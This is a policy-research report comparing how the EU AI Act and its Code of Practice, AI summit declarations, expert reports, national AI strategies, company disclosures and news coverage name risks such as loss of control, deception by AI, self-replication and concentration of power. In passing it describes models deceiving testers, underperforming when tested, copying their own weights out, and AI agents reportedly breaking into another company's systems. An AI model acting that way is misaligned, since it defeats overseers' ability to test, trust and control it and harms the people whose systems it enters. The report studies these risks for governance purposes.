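The passage closest to the four risks is in the preamble, whose numbered paragraphs, called recitals, explain the law and guide its interpretation but create no duties. *Recital 110*, as reproduced by the European Commission, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". It also names bias and harm to privacy, but not deception by AI or concentration of power.

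Legislators attribute this list to "international approaches", and most of it does come from elsewhere. The wording on control comes from the declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the wording on self-replication comes from a code of conduct the G7 countries had agreed two days earlier. International texts can therefore enter binding law quickly, at least when legislators are drafting at the time.

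The duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, poses such a risk. These developers have to evaluate their models, particularly before first putting them on the market, and document attempts to make them misbehave, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* shows.

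### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers all six risks, which no national strategy examined so far does.

The risks fall into two tiers. Developers must always assess four "specified" risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a longer list of examples and work out which apply to their model. That list includes discrimination, privacy and concentration of power, though concentration of power is left undefined. Loss of control therefore ranks above bias and privacy, the reverse of the usual order.

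Deception and self-replication are among the possible causes of loss of control. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others", including when a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

A developer that follows the Code has to take these steps:

1. Write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each specified risk, the framework sets measurable levels of danger, at least one of which the model has not yet reached.
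2. Test the model with up-to-date methods that reduce the chance of the model deceiving its testers. Qualified outsiders must also test it, unless it is similar to a model already judged safe or the developer searches for evaluators and finds none.
3. Compare the results with the framework, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures before going ahead, such as holding the model back, restricting it or recalling it.
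4. Guard unreleased models against theft, including by the model itself, for example by running them in isolated environments.
5. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the release, normally by the day the model goes on the market.
6. Report serious incidents. If a model copies its own weights out of secure storage in a serious security breach, the developer has five days from learning of it.

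These measures are much more specific than the emergency controls in China's first framework or the human oversight that India recommends. The weakness is that each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. One company might accept a model that hides its abilities in one test out of 100 while another might not, and both could be following the Code if they justified their choices well enough for the AI Office.

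Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The Code is the EU's most detailed text on loss of control, but Samwald and colleagues also list promoting the use of trustworthy AI among its objectives.

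### Where the law stands in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in mid-2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
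| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year, partly because the technical standards were late. It left the duties on general-purpose models in force, so their developers already have to assess loss of control. An employer that sorts job applications with AI has until the end of 2027 to meet the Act's rules. Older European laws on discrimination and data protection still cover the employer, so bias and privacy remain regulated during the delay.

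*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only provided more time. Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, attributes the changes to the political debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. So far, that debate has mostly been about familiar risks, and it has not changed the obligations on loss of control.

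The high-risk rules will eventually be backed by official European standards, and a company that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. The Code serves in their place, but following it does not give companies that presumption.

The table codes the four European texts. For the AI Act it covers only recital 110.

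| Text | Bias | Privacy | Loss of control | Deception by AI | Autonomous replication | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Yes, in health data | Near miss: data security | No | No | No | Narrower sense: foreign dependence |
| Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Yes, briefly | Footnote only | Near miss: farmers' decisions | No | No | Narrower sense: foreign dependence, large technology firms |
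| AI Act, recital 110, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes (borderline) | No | Yes | No |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter, July 2025 | Yes, to be considered | Yes, to be considered | Yes, with measures | Yes, with measures | Yes, with measures | Yes (borderline), to be considered |

### Four summits and their declarations

Since 2023, governments have met at four AI summits, and at each one most of them signed a non-binding joint text.

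At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They attributed the danger to deliberate misuse or "issues of control", a phrase the EU later copied into its law. This is a borderline case of naming loss of control, since the signatories did not describe a system that people cannot stop. They also mentioned bias and privacy, but not replication, and their only reference to deception was to "deceptive content" such as deepfakes.

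The signatories were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which covers safety, innovation and inclusivity in general terms. A day later, ministers from a larger group signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which goes further on the four risks than any other summit text. The ministers wrote that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", and from "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit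 human approval or permission.

That passage covers deception and replication in full. Loss of control is again borderline, for the same reason as in Biden's executive order, which has similar wording. The ministers also promised to work on thresholds in time for the next summit. A threshold is the level of capability at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Sixteen developers pledged to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable.

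Twenty-seven countries and the EU backed the ministerial statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new since the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed that declaration but did not sign this statement, although China took part in the meeting.

The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but repeated none of the warnings about control, deception or replication. The closest it came to the four risks was a call for "avoiding market concentration", which is concentration of power in its narrower sense. A coder should record control, deception and replication as absent, because referring to an earlier declaration is not the same as naming the risks in it.

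The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government objected that the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

India hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. At publication, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, with voluntary measures by industry, and most of the text covers access, skills, science, energy and growth. It does not name loss of control, deception by AI or replication. The companies' pledges had also changed, and developers promised in New Delhi to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

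| Summit text | Loss of control | Deception by AI | Autonomous replication | Concentration of power | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes (borderline) | Near miss: deceptive content | No | No | None among the major AI powers |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes (borderline), with plans for thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | China |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No | Narrower sense: market concentration | United States, Britain |
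| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | Near miss: wider access to AI | None among the major AI powers |

The summit texts therefore stopped mentioning the three risks after May 2024, although the evidence for them was getting stronger. Wider participation does not fully explain this. The participants at Bletchley included both the United States and China and still agreed on a sentence about control, which the much larger group in New Delhi could have reused.

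### What the expert reports cover

Governments started the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley, and about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of its expert advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the report and also co-chaired the drafting of the European Code. His role in both may be one reason they describe loss of control in similar terms.

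The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bias and loss of control came under malfunctions, and privacy and market concentration under systemic risks. The experts treated deception and autonomous replication as abilities that could help a system undermine human control, so neither had its own section. They disagreed widely on how likely loss of control was. Some considered it implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention because of its severity.

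The 2026 edition, with its narrower scope, keeps the section on loss of control but drops market concentration along with bias and privacy.

United Nations reports rank the risks differently. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by an advisory body the secretary-general appointed, groups risks by who or what might be harmed, from individuals to the economy and the environment. It lists discrimination and threats to privacy, and it puts "power concentration" and technological dependency among the risks to the economy. The concentration of wealth and power was among the leading concerns in the body's survey of experts. The survey also covered unintended autonomous action by AI systems, but that category is too broad to count as loss of control. Deception appears mainly as something done to the public, and self-copying systems are not listed.

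| Risk | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governing AI for Humanity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Own section | Outside its scope | Yes |
| Privacy | Own section | Outside its scope | Yes |
| Loss of control | Own section | Own section | Near miss: unintended autonomous action |
| Deception by AI | Under loss of control | Under loss of control | Near miss: deceiving the public |
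| Autonomous replication | Under loss of control | Under loss of control | Not on its list |
| Concentration of power | Narrower sense: market concentration | Foreword only | Yes (borderline) |

The two reports complement each other fairly well. The safety report is strong on what AI systems might do by themselves, and the UN report is strong on who might gain power from them, so a government that relied on only one would get a partial list of risks.

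Also in 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology. They promised to ensure human oversight, which is closely related to loss of control but doesn't name it as a risk. They also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly set up the 40-member panel in 2025 to assess evidence on AI's risks and opportunities in yearly reports, which any later comparison of UN texts should include.

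### Whether governments repeat the risks at home

Nigeria's ministry published its draft list of 25 AI risks only three months after the country signed the Seoul statement. The list includes misaligned goals but not AI that deceives its overseers or copies itself. The ministry seems to have relied on its business sources and not on the statement.

Kenya signed at Bletchley and Seoul and nominated an expert to the safety report's panel. Its 2025 strategy lists eight public concerns, which include none of the three risks from the Seoul passage. That list records what Kenyans told the government, so it is weaker evidence than a list that officials drew up.

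Britain, the host at Bletchley, left all three out of its 2025 action plan. India signed at Seoul and then named loss of control in its guidelines, but only in passing, and the guidelines do not mention replication. The United States signed under Biden, but Trump's action plan mentions none of the three as a danger. *Time* reported that his administration declined to back the 2026 safety report.

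Of these five signatories, two name loss of control in their national strategies, both borderline cases, and none name deception or replication. Five countries are too few to estimate a general rate, and signing a declaration or sitting on a panel does not commit a government to every warning in the text. Still, relying on summit declarations instead of reading national strategies would make concern about advanced AI look much more common than it is.

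The Seoul warnings do appear elsewhere. The EU wrote all three risks into its Code 14 months after the summit. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for replication skills, and China, which had not signed, covers all three risks in its safety frameworks. In all three cases, the warnings appear in texts written for developers and testers but not in the same governments' promotional plans.

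## What the documents have in common, and why some risks go unnamed

By comparing the risks each document names, we can check whether other governments keep warnings about advanced AI out of their promotional plans, as Britain, China and the EU do. We can also test the usual explanations for why documents omit certain risks.

### Seventeen texts in one table

The table is this report's own reading of 17 selected texts, not a published count. Ten are plans, in which a government or a union of states sets out how it wants to build and use AI. Seven are governance texts, which contain rules, principles or safety measures. The cells use these codes:

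- **Absent:** the writers do not name the risk.
- **Named:** they name it without a measure against it.
- **Measure:** they name it and set out a measure, however weak.
- **Near miss:** they write about something else in similar words, or only about a narrower sense of the risk. This counts as absent.

An asterisk marks a borderline case. A dash means the risk is outside the text's scope or the coded passages are inconclusive. The Kenyan codes cover only the list of public concerns, the AI Act codes cover only recital 110, and the Chinese row combines all three versions of the safety framework.

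| Text | Type | Bias | Privacy | Loss of control | Deception by AI | Autonomous replication | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, National Strategy, 2018 | Plan | Measure | Measure | Absent | Absent | Absent | Near miss |
| UK, National AI Strategy, 2021 | Plan | Measure | Measure | Measure* | Near miss | Absent | Near miss |
| African Union, Continental Strategy, 2024 | Plan | Measure | Measure | Near miss | Near miss | Absent | Near miss |
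| Nigeria, draft strategy, 2024 | Plan | Measure | Measure | Named* | Near miss | Absent | Named* |
| UK, action plan and response, 2025 | Plan | Absent | Near miss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Near miss |
| Kenya, AI Strategy, 2025 | Plan | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Near miss |
| EU, AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | Plan | Named | Near miss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Near miss |
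| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | Plan | Near miss | Near miss | Absent | Near miss | Absent | Absent |
| China, AI Plus, 2025 | Plan | Named | – | Absent | Absent | Absent | – |
| EU, Apply AI Strategy, 2025 | Plan | Named | Named* | Near miss | Absent | Absent | Near miss |
| UK, white paper, 2023 | Governance | Measure | Measure | Measure* | Near miss | Absent | Absent |
| US, Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Governance | Measure | Measure | Measure* | Measure | Measure | Near miss |
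| EU, AI Act, 2024 | Governance | Named | Named | Named* | Absent | Named | Absent |
| China, safety frameworks, 2024–2026 | Governance | Measure | Measure | Measure | Measure | Named | Near miss |
| EU, Code of Practice, 2025 | Governance | Named | Named | Measure | Measure | Measure | Named* |
| India, Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Governance | Measure | Measure | Measure* | Near miss | Absent | Near miss |
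| US, White House accord, 2026 | Governance | – | – | Near miss | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Counting borderline cases as named and ignoring the dashes gives these totals:

| Risk | Plans that name it | Governance texts that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Privacy | 6 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| Loss of control | 2 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Deception by AI | 0 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Autonomous replication | 0 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
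| Concentration of power | 1 of 9 | 1 of 7 |

Bias and privacy appear in nearly all the documents. Loss of control, deception and replication appear mostly or only in governance texts, and concentration of power hardly appears in those or in the plans. The totals for loss of control depend heavily on borderline cases. A strict coder who rejected all of those cases would find the risk in none of the plans and in only two governance texts, the Chinese frameworks and the European Code.

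Part of the gap between plans and governance texts comes from the choice of texts. The Chinese frameworks and the European Code are in the table because they have unusually detailed passages on loss of control, and a random set of governance texts would probably have fewer such passages. A fairer comparison uses texts that the same authorities issued at about the same time. China's AI Plus came out a month before the second version of TC260's framework, and the European Code came out between the two European plans. In both China and Europe, loss of control and replication appear only in the governance text.

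Concentration of power is a near miss in ten of the 17 texts. In nine of them, officials write about companies that dominate a market or hoard data, or about dependence on foreign suppliers. Deception is a near miss in six texts, and in five of them the deceivers are people who use AI to make deepfakes or spread misinformation. In both cases officials describe a familiar culprit, such as a foreign company or a fraudster. Replication has no near misses, probably because it has no everyday counterpart that a drafter might mention by chance.

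### Five explanations for the gaps

Officials may leave out a risk because no law or regulator covers it. Hung and colleagues offered a version of this explanation for the American documents, and the 2021 British strategy shows how it could work. The UK government listed the regulators that already dealt with AI, including those for data protection, competition, and equality and human rights, and defended this arrangement partly by arguing that the harms were "often non-AI, or extensions of non-AI, issues". Biased hiring and leaked medical records fit that description, but an AI system that copies itself to avoid being switched off does not.

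The same ministers named non-aligned AGI even though no regulator covered it, but the lack of one affected the remedy they could offer. They could point to the Equality Act for bias, but on AGI they could only promise an assessment. They also admitted that with so many separate regulators, some issues might "fall between the gaps".

Indian officials had the same difficulty. The February 2026 summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, lists existing bodies for cyber incidents, cybercrime, critical infrastructure and data protection, but connects none of them with loss of control.

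Legal categories therefore explain the measures better than they explain which risks officials name. They also help explain why the documents treat concentration of power as market concentration, which competition authorities already handle. They cannot explain why the American plan of 2025 discusses ideological bias but not discrimination, which is an established legal category.

Another possibility is that governments ignore risks from systems their own companies don't build. This fits deception and replication well. In the table, only the United States (in an order that Trump later revoked), China and the EU name either risk, and these three produced the most top AI models in 2023, according to figures in Kenya's strategy. Loss of control does not fit, because India and Nigeria name it, if only in borderline form, while the American and British plans of 2025 do not, even though Britain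 has a leading developer in DeepMind. I think having developers at home gives officials more detailed knowledge of what can go wrong but doesn't determine whether they raise the subject. Limited resources, the usual defence of omissions in African strategies, cannot explain the British and American omissions either.

A lack of evidence does not seem to be the only reason plans leave out risks. If it were, newer plans should name more of them. But none of the six plans from 2025 names loss of control, deception or replication, while two of the four older plans name loss of control. British ministers did so in 2021, even though they noted that AI's promised breakthroughs had been "about 20 years away" since the 1950s.

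New evidence seems to affect governance texts. TC260 added deception to its framework in 2026, after companies reported that models had misled their testers. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, which the UN's scientific panel on AI called one of "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control. Only two documents in the table are more recent than the break-in, China's third framework and the White House accord, and both cover models that get into outside systems. Plans written in 2027 will be a better test, because lack of evidence will no longer be a plausible reason for leaving out loss of control.

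The explanation that best fits the 2025 plans is that governments had assigned the risk to another body or document. China and the EU had their governance texts, Britain had its AI Security Institute, and the United States had CAISI. Unlike the other explanations, this one also accounts for why familiar risks get less attention in some of the same plans. Privacy is only a near miss in the British and American plans and in one of the European ones, and the British plan omits bias altogether. Officials who left out only the advanced risks might have been dismissing them, but those who also left out privacy, which has its own laws and regulators in Britain and the EU, were more likely leaving the whole subject to colleagues.

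A government can handle a risk elsewhere and still name it in its AI strategy. In 2021 the UK government said that its strategy did not stand alone, and listed related work on cybersecurity, defence and national resilience. It still named the long-term risk, and promised to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". The 2025 plan could have named the risk in a single sentence like that one.

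Delegation also does not explain gaps in the governance texts, because those are the documents to which other officials would refer the subject. Neither the British white paper nor the Indian guidelines covers replication or AI that deceives its overseers.

Finally, officials may hesitate to publish a warning that experts dispute. In a research paper on frontier AI, the UK government reported that debate had intensified over whether and when AGI might arrive. The paper argued that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, so a frontier model could be dangerous without being an AGI. It also presented five scenarios for 2030 instead of a single forecast. Other officials could have handled disputed risks the same way.

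Disagreement seems to lead officials to describe a risk vaguely more often than to omit it. Of the eight texts that name loss of control, six are borderline cases.

None of the five explanations fully accounts for the omission of concentration of power. Competition law helps explain why officials write about dominant companies, but not why they stop there. I suspect self-interest plays a part. British ministers wanted a stake in the new power, American officials want to keep it, and the Nigerian ministry saw a reason to compete. A government that hopes to hold more of this power has little reason to list it as a danger. This is only an inference, since none of the texts explains the omission.

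### Whether governments are unusual

Governments are not the only ones that leave out the risks specialists fear most. The best evidence of what specialists fear is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

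Each expert rated only the risks they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an authoritarian regime locked in across the world. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" measures that were worth their cost.

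The experts rated five risks as most severe if no new measures are taken: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Neither discrimination nor privacy is among them. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for the three categories closest to the four risks.

| Category | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
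|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |

The survey includes deception and self-proliferation under dangerous capabilities and gives no separate figure for either. The order of the top risks is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for power centralisation, 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, overlaps heavily with the one for dangerous capabilities.

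The experts may also be too worried. People who specialise in a danger and volunteer for a survey about it probably rate it higher than others would. Earlier forecasting research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa, so the survey is weak evidence that African governments have the wrong priorities.

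The experts in the survey disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, than about risks such as cybercrime. The more disputed risks overlap considerably with those that plans omit. But the experts disagreed mainly about how likely the worst outcomes were, not about whether the risks deserved attention. A government could therefore name a risk and say that its likelihood is uncertain.

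For most of the 24 risks, the experts gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Much of the same research team then examined what companies say about AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. The team collected 539 public documents, mostly in early 2026, and recorded every risk that a company acknowledged, whether or not it described a response. A language model did the first coding, and people checked every classification.

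Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62 per cent.

| Risk category | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 2% | 0.2% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% |

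Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. Companies that build the technology did only a little better. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged that AI might pursue its own goals. The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange, so it probably understates how much the leading developers write about misaligned AI.

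Companies therefore resemble the national plans in mentioning bias and privacy far more often than the four risks. They say less about the four than the American federal documents do, and those documents mention dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination. Saeri and colleagues note that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that would harm the public. Governments have less of an excuse, since protecting the public from such harm is part of their job.

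News coverage follows a different order. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to summarise the harms reported in 12,385 articles and sort them into the MIT repository's seven broad domains. The model's choices closely matched the researchers' own on 300 harms they had sorted by hand. The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered each of three domains.

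| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Privacy and security ranked second to last among the seven domains in news coverage, so the prominence of privacy in government texts does not simply reflect the headlines. India's attention to bias doesn't either. Indian outlets covered discrimination less than outlets in the other five countries did, yet every version of the Indian government's list of risks since November 2025 includes bias.

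The domains are too broad to show how often journalists write about the four risks. Concentration of power shares a domain with job losses and energy use, and misaligned AI shares one with unreliable software. The sample may also miss some of the more specialised reporting, because Allaham and colleagues could download only the articles outside paywalls, about a sixth of those they had selected.

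The examples from American outlets are more revealing than the percentages. On the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning ones wrote about human extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. Right-leaning outlets also gave the most space to discrimination and toxic content (36.1 per cent of their articles), by which they often meant bias against conservatives. They complained, for example, that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Trump's orders and plan of July 2025 adopted this meaning of bias, and one of the orders contains a very similar complaint. The plan leaves out loss of control, which right-leaning outlets had also covered.

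## Does presenting AI as a net benefit predict what is left out?

The five explanations in the last section do not cover how governments present AI as a whole. Officials who assume that AI is good on balance may have less reason to mention risks that could prove them wrong. A rough test is possible only for the African strategies, where the pattern weakly supports this idea, but not enough to rule out chance. Texts from Britain, China and India count against any strong version of it.

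### The hypothesis and the mechanism behind it

The hypothesis has two parts. First, among national AI strategies of similar date, length and type from countries with similar incomes, those that present AI as a net benefit are less likely to name loss of control, deception by AI, autonomous replication or concentration of power. Second, this framing makes less difference, or none, to whether a strategy names bias and privacy. A test of the first part alone could not rule out that optimistic officials simply write less about every risk.

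The proposed mechanism is that officials who treat AI's net benefit as settled focus on obtaining the benefits, so they notice a harm mainly when it hinders adoption. Bias and privacy problems do hinder it, because patients who expect a hospital's software to misjudge them or leak their records will refuse to use it. Fixing these problems builds trust and increases adoption, so a minister can promise the fixes and wider adoption together.

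Permanently losing control of AI is a different kind of harm, because hardly any gain in productivity would make up for it, and the remedy may be to build AI more slowly or not to build some systems at all. Naming this risk reopens the question of whether AI is a net benefit, which the officials had treated as settled. Naming concentration of power reopens it too, because even if AI produces large gains, a few people may end up with them.

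In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan come close to stating this mechanism. They argue that once a government has established AI as a development opportunity, safety concerns can seem "secondary or even obstructive". They add that optimism shapes what governments think needs governing.

The mechanism has weak points. The argument about trust applies as easily to deception as to bias, since a bank that learns a model lied to its testers has good reason not to buy it. An optimist can also see loss of control as an obstacle to growth, as Ding Xuexiang did when he compared safety to a car's brakes.

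Iluobe and Selvan point out that near-term harms have identifiable victims, who put pressure on politicians at home. That pressure would also lead strategies to name bias more often than self-replication, which has no such victims yet. The ranking of risks therefore can't show that framing matters. To show that, we would need to find that strategies presenting AI as a net benefit name different risks from strategies that don't.

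### What research on framing has found

In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied the emotional language of 22 strategies from the European Economic Area, published between September 2017 and February 2020. They coded passages by hand for emotions such as fear, hope and pride, then used software to class each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. They also interviewed three people who had worked on strategies, and one of the researchers sat on three drafting committees over six months.

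Bucher and colleagues found that most sentences are neutral or positive, but negative ones recur in most of the documents. Optimistic governments therefore write about dangers too, and the kind of danger matters more than the number. The examples quoted are mostly about unemployment, discrimination, privacy and falling behind other countries. Falling behind is a fear of having too little AI, and the remedy is more of it. The Belgian strategy contains both hope and fear within a few lines, saying that AI "can set us free" but that Belgium is "at risk of falling behind".

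One Italian passage lists systems that work with "increasingly reduced if not absent human control" among the ways AI can raise productivity. The researchers reasonably coded it as hopeful, but a keyword search for "human control" would have found it and made it look like a warning.

The interviews offer some direct support for the mechanism. One adviser complained of media "hysteria" about AI, and Bucher and colleagues conclude that officials wanted their strategies to steady public emotion as well as mobilise people. Officials with that aim have a reason to leave out the most alarming scenarios, though nobody says in the published quotations that this happened.

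Bucher and colleagues did not test whether hopeful strategies omit more risks. They suggest that later research examine whether overly optimistic rhetoric may "downplay governance needs". The strategies they studied appeared more than three years before the first AI Safety Summit. They also found that governments across Europe tell much the same story about AI, and they cite earlier work suggesting that a common story protects officials from blame. This similarity makes any test harder, because if governments copy both the optimism and the list of risks from one another, the two will appear together even if neither causes the other.

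Maas (2026), in *(Re)framing Sustainability in National AI Strategies*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, looks directly at omission, though of a risk outside the six. She examined how seven official documents from Austria, France and Ireland deal with the environmental cost of AI, reading them closely for recurring patterns and for what their authors left out or put in footnotes. She found four ways in which the drafters kept the subject small:

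- They reduced "the environment" to energy use and carbon emissions, leaving out water, mining and electronic waste.
- They gave far more space to competing aims, such as competitiveness and digital sovereignty.
- They presented AI as a tool against climate change.
- They left the problem to future technology and future policy.

Austria's 2021 strategy says that possible dangers must be resolutely countered but does not name them. Maas argues that the strategy presents AI's benefits as given and its risks as "negligible or at least solvable". She thinks officials who have already decided to spread AI will probably leave out problems they can't easily solve.

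Ireland's strategy presents a harm as an opportunity. Data centres used about 21 per cent of the country's metered energy, according to a figure Maas cites. In its 2024 update, the Irish government mentions the growing demand and presents it as a chance to attract investment in offshore wind. It does not discuss local opposition or the strain on the grid.

Environmental harm is a useful comparison because it is well documented and environmental regulators already exist, so a lack of evidence or of a legal category would not explain its omission. But it tends to grow as people use AI more, so the remedy may be less AI, as with loss of control. If optimistic governments leave it out too, that would support the explanation that they omit risks whose remedy may be less AI.

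The American counts fit this reading, but they support it only weakly because many of the documents are narrow. In the data of Hung and colleagues, 38 of the 684 federal documents mention environmental harm, and only two give it good coverage. The same number, 38, mention AI pursuing its own goals.

Other parts of Maas's evidence suggest that a document's purpose matters more than its optimism. The fullest accounts of environmental harm are in an Austrian ethics guide for civil servants and a French roadmap for greener digital technology, neither of which was written mainly to spread AI. Austria's 2024 update is still optimistic, yet the government made AI's own climate neutrality a priority, which it had not done in 2021. Maas says she chose the documents to explore narratives, not to compare the countries systematically, and she had no pessimistic strategies for comparison.

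### A worked test on the African strategies

Iluobe and Selvan's grades for 14 African frameworks allow a rough test of whether net-benefit framing predicts omissions. The grade closest to that framing is development emphasis, but all 14 frameworks score high on it, so it can't predict how they differ in what they leave out.

Tone does vary. The table compares it with the grade for safety.

| Tone | Frameworks | Low on safety | Medium or higher |
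|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Instrumental | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The share with a low grade falls from 75 per cent to 38 per cent to zero, as the hypothesis predicts. With so few texts, chance could produce the same pattern. Fisher's exact test, a method for small tables, measures how easily. Suppose that tone and safety are unrelated, and that six of the 14 frameworks are low on safety whatever their tone. There are 1,001 ways to pick which four are enthusiastic. In 160 of them, exactly three of the four are low on safety, and in 15 all four are. The probability of a result at least as lopsided as the real one is therefore:

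p = (160 + 15) / 1,001 ≈ 0.17

Researchers usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 0.05 before they reject chance as an explanation. This p-value is one-sided, meaning it counts only results in the predicted direction. Also counting equally unlikely results in the other direction raises it to 0.24.

Changing one grade could change the p-value a lot. It would be 0.03 if Iluobe and Selvan had graded Ghana low on safety instead of medium-high, and 0.45 if they had graded Egypt medium instead of low. A test that uses the full order from enthusiastic to cautious gives a p-value of 0.09.

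The link looks stronger in their separate grades for speeches and press releases, but it depends on how Nigeria and Zambia are classified. Four of the 11 speakers have a purely enthusiastic tone, and three of those four are low on safety, compared with one of the other seven (p = 0.09). Nigeria and Zambia have a tone between enthusiastic and instrumental. If they count as enthusiastic, all four low grades fall among the six enthusiastic speakers and none among the other five (p = 0.045). This choice determines whether the result is significant, so researchers have to make it before they see the safety grades.

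Even a larger sample and a very low p-value would not show whether presenting AI as a net benefit predicts which risks a strategy omits. Iluobe and Selvan graded tone and safety from the same texts, and they define a cautious tone as the view that AI needs restraint. A reader who has just found several pages on risk will probably call the text cautious, so the two grades are not independent. Their safety grade is also too broad to show whether enthusiastic governments omit loss of control or deception in particular.

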